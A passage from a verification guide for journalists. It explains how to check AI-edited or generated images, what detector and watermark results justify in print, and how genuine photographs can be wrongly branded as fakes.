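In the same interviews, the verification trainer Henk van Ess describes "hybrid" pictures that are authentic except for one detail, such as a badge on a soldier's uniform. A whole-image detector will probably miss such a small edit, and a reporter who confirms the place and date may also find nothing wrong, so someone has to check the badge itself. Van Ess says in GIJN's *Guide du journaliste pour détecter les contenus générés par l'IA* that checking takes hours or days, while making the fake takes minutes.

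### What to publish

Lead Stories put "FAKE Image" in its headline, gave both tools' results with screenshots and archived pages, and let readers follow the other evidence. Its finding was about the image, and calling the whole post false would have gone too far because Reuters did report on the hearing.

Full Fact also names the evidence when it publishes. Its check of a picture of the British home secretary in a keffiyeh, *AI image of Shabana Mahmood wearing keffiyeh headscarf circulating online* (2026), cites a SynthID watermark from OpenAI's tools, so readers can repeat the test. Readers can't check a detector score in the same way if it is published on its own.

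| What the check found | What it supports in print |
|---|---|
| A copy dated before the event | The picture doesn't show this event |
| The original of an edited picture | The picture is altered, with both versions side by side |
| A watermark, and nothing that contradicts it | An AI tool made or edited this file |
| A high detector score alone | Nothing yet; keep investigating |
| No watermark and a low score | "We found no sign of manipulation", but not "authentic" |
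| Tools that disagree, and no outside evidence | "We could not establish whether this is genuine" |

### Real pictures that people call fake

The same errors can discredit genuine photographs. In *XPlainVerse*, people judged a third of the real pictures to be manipulated, and Lin and colleagues' political collection includes genuine pictures that somebody had wrongly called fake. Imogen Piper, a visual forensics reporter at The Washington Post, told the interviewers that synthetic media is eroding trust in images generally. This evidence shows that people readily make false accusations, but it doesn't measure how often those accusations succeed.

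People can use a detector's result to claim that a real event was a hoax. Anyone could have done this with the SynthID result for one of the five politicians' images. A hostile person could even create such a result by making a trivial change to a genuine photograph in an AI editor and sharing the copy with its new watermark. The result would be correct, since AI did edit the copy, but the event would still have happened. A journalist who finds the earlier, unmarked copy can show both, and can ask the photographer for the frames taken just before and after it, which are much harder to fake as a set.
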